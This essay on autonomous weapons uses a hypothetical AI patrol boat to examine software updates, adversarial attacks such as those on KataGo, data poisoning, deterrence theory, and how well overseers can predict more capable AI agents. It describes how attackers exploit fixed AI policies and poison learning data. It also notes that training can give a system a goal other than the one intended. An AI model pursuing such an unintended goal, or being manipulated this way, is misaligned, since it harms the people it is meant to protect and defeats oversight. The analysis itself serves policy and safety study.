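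Engineers have also changed the software of a full-sized combat aircraft very quickly. The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used to test AI pilots. DARPA reported that its teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. That September, the aircraft flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could take over, so the engineers could test software that was not yet trusted to fly without a pilot aboard.

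The Pentagon usually updates its software more slowly. DAU's *Software Acquisition* describes one purchasing route whose rules require a new release at least once a year, with security fixes sooner if necessary. With one release a year, an enemy who needs 10 days to find a trick would have the advantage for 97% of the year. A new system's first security authorisation can take six months to three years, according to a working-group report quoted by FedTech (2025).

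The Pentagon tried to speed up updates with its AI strategy of 9 January 2026. Under the strategy, summarised in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a main criterion for purchases is whether the latest AI models can be deployed within 30 days of their public release. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The strategy also created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, including some on testing and certification.

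The 30-day target may not help much against an enemy who studies the software. The enemy can also get a publicly released model, perhaps weeks before American forces use it. The military version may have different instructions and tools, but the KataGo results suggest that some tricks would carry over.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, now requires testers to build operational evaluations into the automated process that checks and delivers new software. Testers must also accept automated test results as evidence if they are realistic enough. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a person must still approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and that teams must record which AI models and versions they used.

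Two later memos continued the effort. One is meant to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The other, dated 30 November, says a planned Autonomous Warfare Command should "operationalize adaptation" and reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

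### One update for the whole fleet

The simplest way to update a fleet is for engineers ashore to collect reports from the boats, change the software and send the same version to all of them. The engineers can test the new version before sending it, and investigators can later find out which version a boat was running.

However, a mistake in the update also reaches every boat. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. A navy could reduce this risk by updating two boats first and waiting a few days before updating the other 48. But the enemy could keep using the old trick on those 48 boats in the meantime.

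Attacks developed against updated boats may also work on boats that haven't been updated. In the nine-round KataGo experiment, the last attacker could beat the version it had trained against and every earlier one. A boat that misses several updates because it is at sea or out of radio contact may therefore be vulnerable to everything the enemy has learned since.

Boats running different versions may also work badly together. Suppose the old software sends a boat toward the nearest contact, while the new software makes each boat guard its own half of the harbour. If a decoy appears in the east, a boat with the old software will leave the western half it was assigned, and the boat with the new software will stay in the east, leaving the west unguarded. With five versions in service, testers would have to check 15 pairings, including pairs of boats with the same version.

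An enemy who took over the update system could install its own software. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This precaution is sensible, but it also means that a manufacturer that discovers a weakness can't fix it until the government approves the change.

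### Switching among approved versions

The navy could do the slow work of preparing, testing and reviewing five versions in peacetime, then switch to a different one each week. Armed forces already keep some radar modes unused until a war so that enemies can't study them.

When an old version returns, the enemy can resume studying it. Suppose a navy rotates through five versions of an autonomous boat's software in a fixed order, running each for a week, and the enemy needs to watch a version for 10 days to learn how to exploit it. The enemy gets seven of those days the first time a version runs and the other three when it returns. By day 66, it knows how to exploit all five. After that, it only has to recognise which version is running. If that takes a day, the boat is exposed for six days in seven.

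Choosing the version at random each night would work better, provided the enemy can't tell which one is running before committing to a raid. The versions also need different weaknesses. The Go program with the new type of network lost to the same attack as KataGo, despite its different internal structure. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, which both programs used.

### Learning at sea

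All the attacks on KataGo relied on the program staying the same while the attacker learned to beat it. Tseng and colleagues suggested, but did not test, defending the program by updating it while an attacker is still learning. A patrol boat that adjusted its own policy from experience would take this defence further, since it would not have to wait for engineers or a radio link to update it.

Learning from its own encounters would also let the enemy influence what the boat learns, an attack known as data poisoning. Suppose the boat inspects vessels from the west only if at least 2% of those it has met there were hostile. So far, five of 200 have been hostile, or 2.5%, so it inspects them. If the enemy then sends 100 harmless fishing boats through the western approach, the share falls to 1.7% and the boat stops inspecting. In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay within a day of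 launch because users had taught it to post abuse.

A network can also lose old skills as it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. After a calm summer spent learning to ignore decoys, the boat might handle an autumn storm worse than it did in spring. KataGo mostly avoided this in the nine-round experiment, and its final version could still beat all the earlier attackers. Only 18% of its training games were against the latest attacker, and its training data still included games from every earlier round. Engineers ashore can keep an archive like this more easily than a small boat can.

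If each boat learned separately, a fleet of 50 would also have 50 different policies after a few weeks, and the original tests would not apply exactly to any of them. To replay an incident, investigators would need a copy of the boat's policy from that moment as well as its seed and sensor records.

The rule on mission parameters in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would limit such learning. The draft does not define these parameters, but they presumably include target types, area and duration. Under this rule, a boat could probably learn to turn more sharply, but not to treat fishing boats as hostile. A cautious designer could freeze the boat's target recognition and limits and let it learn only how to manoeuvre.

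### Which changes need a new review?

The same draft says states should review modifications that significantly change how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or what effects it is expected to have. Changing how often the patrol boat uses each channel should not require a new legal review if the original review covered both channels. Retraining the network that distinguishes warships from ferries should require one, even if the engineers don't change any code.

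The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires suitable tests after any change to a weapon that has finished initial operational testing. The tests must check for new "operating states". If the navy adds a night-patrol mode to an autonomous boat, for example, testers may have to examine how the boat behaves in that mode. If engineers change how the boat switches between modes, the whole system may need a new operational test.

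A weapon may need new approval from senior officials if its algorithms change substantially or if enemy countermeasures change. A new countermeasure could therefore be both the reason for an update and the reason the update needs approval. Yet before the weapon enters service, the same officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The analyst Zachary Kallenborn pointed out to Breaking Defense that the exemption from senior review for some defensive weapons also covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, under similar conditions. A gun that protects the patrol boat from drones would therefore not need senior approval, either at first or after an update, but the testing rules would still apply.

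The directive requires retesting to confirm that changes have not degraded critical safety features. An update could leave all of those features intact and still make the boat easier to lure away. The directive's general requirement that systems perform well against adaptive adversaries should cover that failure, but a tester in a hurry might check only the safety features.

Small changes can also add up, even if none of them looks significant alone. If each of 12 monthly updates raises the rate at which the boat mistakes ferries for warships by 5%, the rate is 80% higher after a year. Reviewers can catch this by comparing each update with both the previous version and the last one they fully reviewed.

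The American rules may also change more often now. NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. According to CSIS, the directive had no fixed revision cycle before.

### How fast can a review be?

Much of the testing can be fast. A thousand computers, each simulating raids in real time, could run 3,000 one-hour raids in three hours. Testers also need to train a new attacker against each important update, because replaying old attacks would not have exposed any flaw in Wu's first repair. The separately trained KataGo attacker won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after training for the equivalent of 500 days on one graphics processor. That training would take a day on 500 processors if the work divided perfectly among them.

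A legal reviewer can't speed up in the same way. If an update changes what the boat might shoot at, the reviewer has to understand the test results, ask for more tests if they look odd, and be free to reject the update. If it only changes how the boat turns, within limits that reviewers have already approved, automated tests and a short check by an engineer might be enough, and the navy could probably release it within a day or two. Reviewing a new target-recognition network could reasonably take weeks, because a mistake could kill the passengers on a ferry.

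Officials can waive some of these steps. The directive's waiver for urgent military need covers the senior review, but not its rules on testing and on legal review of modifications. The new board's power may be broader, because it can waive requirements that don't come from statute, and the directive is only departmental policy. The board can't waive the operational testing that Congress has required by law.

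A navy under attack can protect its boat without using an untested repair. While reviewers examine a new version, the commander can restrict the boat to the western channel, return to an older approved version that resists the trick, or put a crewed launch beside it. These measures may make the boat less useful for a while, but they give the reviewers time to finish.

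## When does a predictable automated response deter?

The patrol boat's regular habits help an enemy who has already decided to raid the harbour. The navy would prefer to deter the raid, and for that it may want intruders to know exactly what the boat will do to them. Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening a consequence, and it fails if the other side doesn't expect the consequence to follow.

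### Why an automatic threat is easier to believe

Threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would hurt the side that made them. Suppose a navy announces that its boat will fire on any armed vessel that crosses a line outside a harbour, although this could start a war. An enemy captain may cross anyway, expecting the commander ashore to decide that one vessel isn't worth a war. If the boat fires automatically, without the commander's approval, the captain can't count on the commander to hold back.

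The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment* (1966), argued that a country can make such a threat credible by giving up its own choice. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so only its enemy can still decide to avoid a clash. The 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but Washington could hardly have ignored their deaths. Norway took a similar approach with a 1949 directive that told officers to mobilise after an armed attack even without a government order, and to treat any order to stop as false.

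Small automatic threats can deter too. Schelling gives the example of tanks on riot duty, which crowds may not fear because running people over or machine-gunning them would be so drastic. A mildly electrified bumper is a more credible threat because it does much less harm and works automatically.

Schelling was more sceptical about automatic nuclear war. In 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American visitor that if the United States sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy similarly promised a full retaliatory response to any nuclear missile launched from Cuba. Schelling thought that such displays could impress people, but that the Soviets would still expect an American government to think again before destroying its own country.

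A software setting is also a weaker commitment than a burned bridge, because an officer can change it back. A weapon that met the deactivation rule in the Geneva draft of December 2025 might well have an off switch. But on the automatic setting, the boat fires if nobody acts, so the captain who crosses the line is betting that someone ashore will notice, decide to stop it and reach the switch in time.

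### A threat that leaves something to chance

A country can also threaten a risk of war instead of certain war. When the provocation is minor, this threat is easier to believe because carrying it out doesn't require anyone to choose war. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". He compared it to two people roped together on a slope that gets steeper toward a cliff. Neither would jump, but either could frighten the other by moving to where they might both slip.

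Schelling's purest example was a box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, with a known chance of starting a total war, and the box's owner can't stop it until the opponent gives in. If the chance is 1% a day, the risk reaches 26% after 30 days. Schelling noted that the more automatic such a device is, the less reason the opponent has to hold out in the hope that its owner will lose their nerve.

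The device may also go off when the opponent has done nothing wrong. Schelling worked out how this limits a threat. Suppose an opponent who defies the threat gains 1 if the threatener does not respond and loses *X* if the threatener does, which happens with probability π. The opponent does better to comply if π*X* is greater than 1 − π, that is, if π is greater than 1/(1 + *X*).

The threatener gains 1 if the opponent complies peacefully and loses *Y* if the response happens. Suppose an accidental response has probability *a*π, so that a more trigger-happy system also has more accidents. The threat is then worth making only if

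(1 − *a*π) − *a*π*Y* > 0, or π < 1/[*a*(1 + *Y*)].

If *X* is 4, the threatened response must have a probability above 20% to deter. Suppose *Y* is 99, because the response could start a war. If accidents are one-fiftieth as likely as intended responses, any probability between 20% and 50% works, but a response that is certain would be worse for the threatener than making no threat. If accidents are a tenth as likely, the upper limit falls to 10%, which is below the 20% needed to deter, so no threat is worth making. A navy that wants an automatic response therefore needs a good estimate of how often the system will fire by mistake.

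An enemy may hold back from an AI system when nobody knows what it will do, but this unpredictability differs from the element of chance that Schelling described. His roulette wheel had published odds, and nobody can publish the odds that a poorly tested neural network will open fire. Schelling also warned defenders against keeping an enemy guessing about whether they want to respond, because the enemy may guess that they don't. Uncertainty deters better when it comes from events that neither side fully controls.

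### Stopping just short of the line

States test one another's commitments in small steps, like the child Schelling described who has been told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

Suppose an enemy can choose an intrusion of size *x* from 0 to 10, and gains *x* if the defender doesn't respond. A response cancels the gain and inflicts a loss of 4. If the enemy knows that the defender responds only at 10, it chooses a size just below 10 and loses nothing.

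Now suppose the defender draws the threshold at random, with every value between 0 and 10 equally likely. An intrusion of size *x* triggers a response with probability *x*/10, so the enemy gains on average

*x*(1 − *x*/10) − 4(*x*/10) = 0.6*x* − 0.1*x*².

This is highest when *x* is 3. The enemy has become much more cautious but still triggers a response 30% of the time. A fixed threshold of 3 would produce similar restraint without any responses, if the enemy believed in it.

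| Defender's rule | Enemy's best intrusion | Chance of a response | Enemy's average gain | Defender's average loss, if a response costs it *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond at 10 | Just under 10 | 0 | Almost 10 | Almost 10 |
| Random threshold from 0 to 10 | 3 | 30% | 0.9 | 2.1 + 0.3*C* |
| Respond at 3 | Just under 3 | 0 | Almost 3 | Almost 3 |

The last column assumes the defender loses whatever the enemy gains from an unanswered intrusion. The random threshold is then better for the defender than a fixed threshold of 3 only if *C* is below 3. *C* might be that low for a warning shot, but it would be far higher for a response that could start a war.

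A heavier penalty makes the random threshold a stronger deterrent. If the enemy loses *L* when it triggers a response, its best intrusion is (10 − *L*)/2, so a loss of 10 or more keeps it out entirely. However, the enemy is least likely to believe that the heaviest penalties will be imposed.

The enemy has to know the threshold is random. If it thinks the defender responds only at 10, it will push almost that far and trigger a response nearly every time. The defender also has to draw a new threshold for each intrusion, or the enemy can find the old one by going slightly further each time.

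The low fixed threshold looks like the best choice, but a human commander might not enforce it. Automation could help, because the boat would respond to an intrusion of 3 even when its commander was tempted to let it go. However, small intrusions are the hardest to tell from honest mistakes. Schelling pointed out that nobody starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across a border. He suggested that a state without fully reliable tripwires might do nearly as well with "an occasional booby trap placed at random".

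A known trigger also attracts people who want the response. Israel, for example, sent drones to make Syrian crews switch on their radars. A militant group that wants two countries to fight could send an armed boat across the navy's line under the other country's flag. The threatened loss of 4 doesn't deter the group, because someone else will suffer it.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The best-known automated deterrent is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the country's leaders. If the link was down, the system was designed to treat the leaders as dead and pass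 the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

Perimeter was only partly automatic, because an official still had to decide whether to retaliate. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could have done little to deter the West before the 1990s, when it became widely known there. It may still have made war less likely, because leaders who trust a system to retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch at the first warning.

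On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong and didn't pass the warning on. A machine that launched on the same warning could have started a nuclear war. Perimeter's trigger was safer because it required both an actual explosion and a loss of contact.

Two American analysts argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated system of its own, because new weapons leave leaders less time to respond. Schwartz and Horowitz write that few scholars agree. China, France, Britain and the United States have made policy commitments to limit AI's role in controlling nuclear weapons.

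### Do people back down from a machine?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read a second version, in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. Some participants read that Putin would decide whether to launch, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

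The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 British adults. On average, those who read about the automated system put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher, than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's red line (20% compared with 11%).

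In February 2024 the researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people but left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, used 117 members of the British parliament, who read all three versions.

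| Average answer from members of parliament | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, AI launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing it, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The politicians thought the automated threat was no more likely than the human one to lead to nuclear use, but they were slightly less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology that nobody can bargain with, or may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from a machine. Automation had only a small effect. Mentioning nuclear weapons at all increased the politicians' opposition about twice as much as handing the decision to a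 computer did.

These experiments also didn't test the hardest part of making an automatic threat, which is convincing the other side that no one can stop it. Participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on, but a real government would have to wonder whether Putin had kept a way to stop it. The threats also had drawbacks for Russia. In the first experiment, an explicit nuclear threat of either kind increased support for British military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament.

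### When both sides automate

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation points out that planners can no longer assume deterrence happens only between people, since machines may have to deter people or other machines.

RAND explored this in a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In the scenario, China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had autonomous weapons. Players changed the weapons' level of autonomy to show resolve, much as Schelling's general burned his bridge.

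The weapons' speed then led to unintended escalation. Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. Instead, people died, and "it was a different game after that". The study concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. It also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. Schelling's account of the Berlin garrison offers a reason: losing a drone puts much less pressure on a government to fight than losing soldiers does.

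Rules that each look restrained can escalate when they interact. If boats from two navies each respond 20% more strongly than the last action against them, the force after 20 responses is about 38 times what it was at the start. Officers who took an hour over each response would have most of a day to notice the problem, but software that responded every second would reach the same point in 20 seconds.

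If one side instead responds with 1.5 times the force used against it and the other with 0.6 times, each pair of responses multiplies the force by 0.9, and the exchange dies down. So a navy can't tell whether its own rule is safe without knowing the other side's. Something similar happened in stock markets in 2010, when automated trading wiped out around a trillion dollars of value within minutes before prices recovered. A naval exchange could do permanent damage, such as sinking a ship.

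Johnson argues in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that replacing human empathy and intuition in strategic decisions will be fundamentally destabilising. But a single wargame can only show that something might happen, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that claims about AI and escalation have mostly gone untested. In 2023 CSIS ran a randomised game in which 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, faced the same crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. Only one of the two groups knew how far its rival had adopted AI.

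In the opening round, the groups' choices did not differ significantly. More than 60% of the players in each group combined military, diplomatic, economic or information measures, and none relied on only one kind. However, with so few players, the game could reliably have detected only a very large difference, of around 50 percentage points on a yes-or-no choice. The result suggests that experienced officials don't panic merely because a rival has AI, but it is weak evidence about weapons that respond by themselves, because people made all the decisions.

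The players in the CSIS game wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to the region, but feared that the rival's automated warning systems might wrongly identify this as preparation for an attack. CSIS also warns that attacking a rival's communications could set off a system like Perimeter by making the leadership appear dead.

### What to reveal and what to hide

Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade of autonomous weapons that attack any foreign vessel that comes too close. He considers the blockade most stable when the weapons attack reliably and the enemy knows they will. If the navy has tested them only in secret, the enemy may doubt that they work and sail in. A navy with unreliable weapons can bluff only until the enemy finds out. Sacks therefore favours testing the weapons openly, though he recognises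 that secrecy protects a military advantage.

A navy can disclose how the boat will respond at the line without revealing everything about how the boat works. The enemy needs to know where the line is, what counts as crossing it and roughly what will follow, but not where the boat is, which decoys fool it or what its radar misses. The 2018 American defence strategy made a similar distinction between commitments and operations.

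A demonstration will still reveal something about how the boat behaves. If foreign observers watch the boat stop 20 intruders out of 20, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 14% of the time in those conditions. That might deter a raider. Twenty trials are far too few to train an attacker like the one that beat KataGo, but they could expose a simple rule, such as always turning toward the nearest contact. The navy could reduce this risk by varying the boat's approach during the demonstration while keeping the result the same.

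It is less clear whether to reveal how strong the response will be. Publishing an upper limit could stop two automated forces from escalating against each other, but an enemy would then know the strongest response an intrusion could bring. A navy that fears accidental war more than a deliberate raid should probably publish the limit.

States also disagree about how to treat an attack on an uncrewed vessel. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone, calling it a hazard to navigation, and the United States called the seizure unlawful. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* cites this as a sign that the thresholds for such vessels are still unsettled. A navy that would treat the sinking of its uncrewed patrol boat as seriously as an attack on a crewed ship has to tell others beforehand. CNAS (2024) recommends that the United States and China agree on confidence-building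 measures for uncrewed systems to avoid dangerous incidents.

Finally, a vessel that approaches the line needs to know how to avoid the response. Schelling stressed that "one more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes that stopping will keep them safe. A boat that sometimes fires on vessels outside the line weakens that belief. The navy should therefore publish which manoeuvres the boat will treat as a retreat, such as turning away and slowing down. An enemy could fake a retreat to get closer, so the boat should hold its fire only while the vessel keeps moving away.

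## Can overseers predict an agent more capable than themselves?

A navy can tell others how its patrol boat will respond at the line only if its own officers know. The officers can easily predict the response while the boat follows a rule they wrote, but prediction becomes harder if the boat's software gets better than they are at guarding a harbour.

A chess novice who watches a world champion play another novice can be almost certain that the champion will win, but can't predict the champion's moves. A novice who could predict them in every position could play the same moves and would be as good as the champion.

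### Where the argument comes from

*Unpredictability of AI* quotes a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote that science-fiction authors felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine a world with machines smarter than people.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others drew a more hopeful conclusion. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, discusses Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win, so they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. Yudkowsky contrasted this with a player who picks legal moves at random, whose moves are also hard to predict but who will predictably lose.

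Whoever builds a system like Deep Blue has to approve its design without knowing what it will do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends this point to agents that design other agents. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied the problem under the name Vingean reflection. An agent that designs a more capable successor can't list the successor's actions and check each one. It has to prove something general, for example that the successor will act only after proving the action safe. But then it has to trust the successor's proofs, and by a theorem of mathematical logic, a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that insisted on proof might therefore be able to approve only successors that reason with a weaker system than its own. Fallenstein and Soares discussed partial solutions but no complete one.

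A navy can accept test results where that agent required proof. But like the agent, it has to approve general statements, such as that the boat never fires outside the harbour, without knowing exactly what the boat will do.

### What the argument proves

Roman Yampolskiy turned the chess argument into a short proof in *Unpredictability of AI*. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

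The proof refutes only the claim that someone can predict every decision. A novice can often predict part of a champion's game, such as the recapture after an exchange of queens, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance. But such predictions don't allow the novice to forecast the whole game. A novice with a 70% chance of guessing each move correctly, independently of the others, would have less than one chance in a million of guessing 40 in a row.

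The proof also assumes that people predict using their own judgment, without carrying out the agent's calculations. A commenter on Arbital asks whether someone who worked through Deep Blue's calculations on paper would have predicted its moves. In practice they would, and a person with the boat's software and random seed can do the same much faster. But the overseer seldom knows the software's inputs before a battle.

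People can also predict the mistakes of an agent more skilled than they are. The program that beat KataGo played Go at a novice level, but it won because KataGo predictably overlooked the ring of stones.

### Why the result can be uncertain too

The novice expects the champion to win on the assumption that the champion wants to, and is wrong if the champion is letting a child win. Overseers can make the same mistake about a boat, because training may give it a different goal from the one its designers intended. A boat rewarded for every night without an intruder, for example, might learn to drive off fishing vessels as well as raiders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, objected to Vinge that people could predict a good deal about a world run by superintelligent machines. They could do so by working out what the machines' creators valued, though this helps only if the machines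 ended up with those values.

The forecast also depends on the opponent. Under the Elo rating system, a chess player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half. This is 0.99 for a lead of 800 points but only 0.64 for a lead of 100. Even if the boat's software is far better than an officer at harbour defence, the raiders' software may be just as good. In that case, the officer can't predict the moves or the winner.

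Unlike chess, real combat also depends on the weather, which is chaotic. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that small uncertainties in chaotic systems grow exponentially, however clever the forecaster. After about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere are less accurate than guesses based on the local climate. If the uncertainty about a naval battle doubled every minute, measuring everything a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 20 minutes.

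Overseers can still make some predictions about a more capable agent, based on what it is physically able to do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Similarly, overseers can predict that a boat without torpedoes won't torpedo a ferry. They can rule out fewer actions with certainty when a system has more equipment and connections.

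### Forecasting where a system will fail

Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a different approach in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*. They train a separate forecaster to predict whether a system will succeed, or stay safe, in a given situation, rather than trying to predict everything it does.

One thought experiment compares six self-driving cars that each score 62.5% on average. One car's results depend on how winding the road is, and another's on how foggy it is, so a simple formula predicts where each will fail. Predicting the failures of two more takes a formula that combines both conditions. The last two fail without any obvious pattern. A passenger who can check the route and the weather forecast would be better off in one of the first two cars.

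The researchers call the conditions in which a forecaster reliably expects success the "validity envelope". They measure the forecaster with a scoring rule such as the Brier score, which gives a penalty of (*p* − *v*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of success and *v* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. No forecaster can bring the average penalty to zero for a system that fails at random. If the system succeeds 80% of the time whatever the conditions, the best forecast is always 0.8, and the average penalty is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

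*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues for putting predictability ahead of performance. That is good advice for a car company, but a navy's enemy can also use predictions of when its systems will fail. Suppose fog covers a harbour on a fifth of nights. One patrol boat fails on every foggy night and never otherwise, while a second fails on a fifth of nights at random. The boats fail equally often, but an enemy who knows the first boat's pattern can wait for fog to attack.

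| | Boat that fails only in fog | Boat that fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 20% | 20% |
| Best forecaster's average penalty | 0 | 0.16 |
| Failure rate when the enemy chooses the night | 100% | 20% |
| The same, if a crewed launch that never fails replaces the boat in fog | 0% | 20% |

The predictable boat is therefore the better choice only if the navy has a launch to cover for it.

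Yampolskiy denies that anyone can predict every action of a more capable agent, and the programme's forecasters don't attempt to, so the two conflict less than the titles suggest. But a forecaster learns from past cases. An enemy will look for situations that those cases don't include, and a more capable system may act in ways that its predecessors' records don't cover.

### Does capability bring consistency?

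Forecasting when systems will fail would matter less if failures disappeared as systems improved. If a boat always succeeded, overseers could predict its success whatever route it took.

Early evidence was discouraging. In 2024 Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and further-trained language models were more accurate overall but still got some easy questions wrong, and gave wrong answers to questions that earlier models would have avoided answering. Those models are now several generations old, and results from 2026 studies are more mixed.

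Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or at random. They split the average error into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a boat ordered to hold a position sits 3 metres too far east on average, and its position varies around that point with a standard deviation of 4 metres. Its average squared error is 3² + 4² = 25, 64% of which comes from random variation. The researchers used similar measures for exam questions and coding tasks, and usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

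The random share of the errors rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question also had more random errors than shorter ones, though they were about as accurate, so the rise can't be explained only by harder questions taking longer.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The random share of their error fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. This share can rise even when behaviour becomes less erratic. If engineers cut the boat's squared bias from 9 to 1 and its variance from 16 to 9, its total error falls from 25 to 10 while the random share rises from 64% to 90%. Most of the remaining error is then hard to forecast.

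An enemy would also find random errors harder to provoke at will. Averaging several answers reduces these errors, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of answers. The boat could use averaging to identify a vessel before firing, but not for the firing itself. Averaging also doesn't correct a mistake the boat makes every time.

Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, knowing a system's goal won't be enough to foresee how it fails. The tasks in their experiments had clear right answers, though, and they warn that systematic errors could dominate where designers specify the training goal badly.

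Newer models are not much more consistent than older ones. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model as an agent five times on each of 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. If an agent completes a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in three of five runs scores 0.04.

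Over the two years, overall reliability improved moderately on customer service and barely at all on the research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The varying order might confuse an enemy a little, but it is a poor substitute for a mixed strategy because nobody chose the probabilities of the different orders.

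An overseer could also rely on a system's own estimate of whether it has succeeded. The probabilities that recent models give are more accurate on average, but on the research tasks they were not noticeably better than earlier models' at distinguishing failed attempts from successful ones. Rabanser and colleagues left out deliberate attacks, so these agents might be even less reliable when an enemy is attacking them.

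Models occasionally fail even at very easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants.

| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in four tries within a group | 100% |
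| Consistent success across repeated tries and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The study also used starting questions chosen because at least one model had failed them, so these rates exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. But a weapon that identified 100 vessels with 97% accuracy would still misidentify about three.

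Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that are easy for people. A weapon that chooses its own targets depends heavily on perception. It might have better sensors and specially trained software, so we can't infer its error rate from these results. But they show that a model's skill at mathematics or programming is weak evidence that it will recognise a ferry every time.

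### Anthropic and the Pentagon

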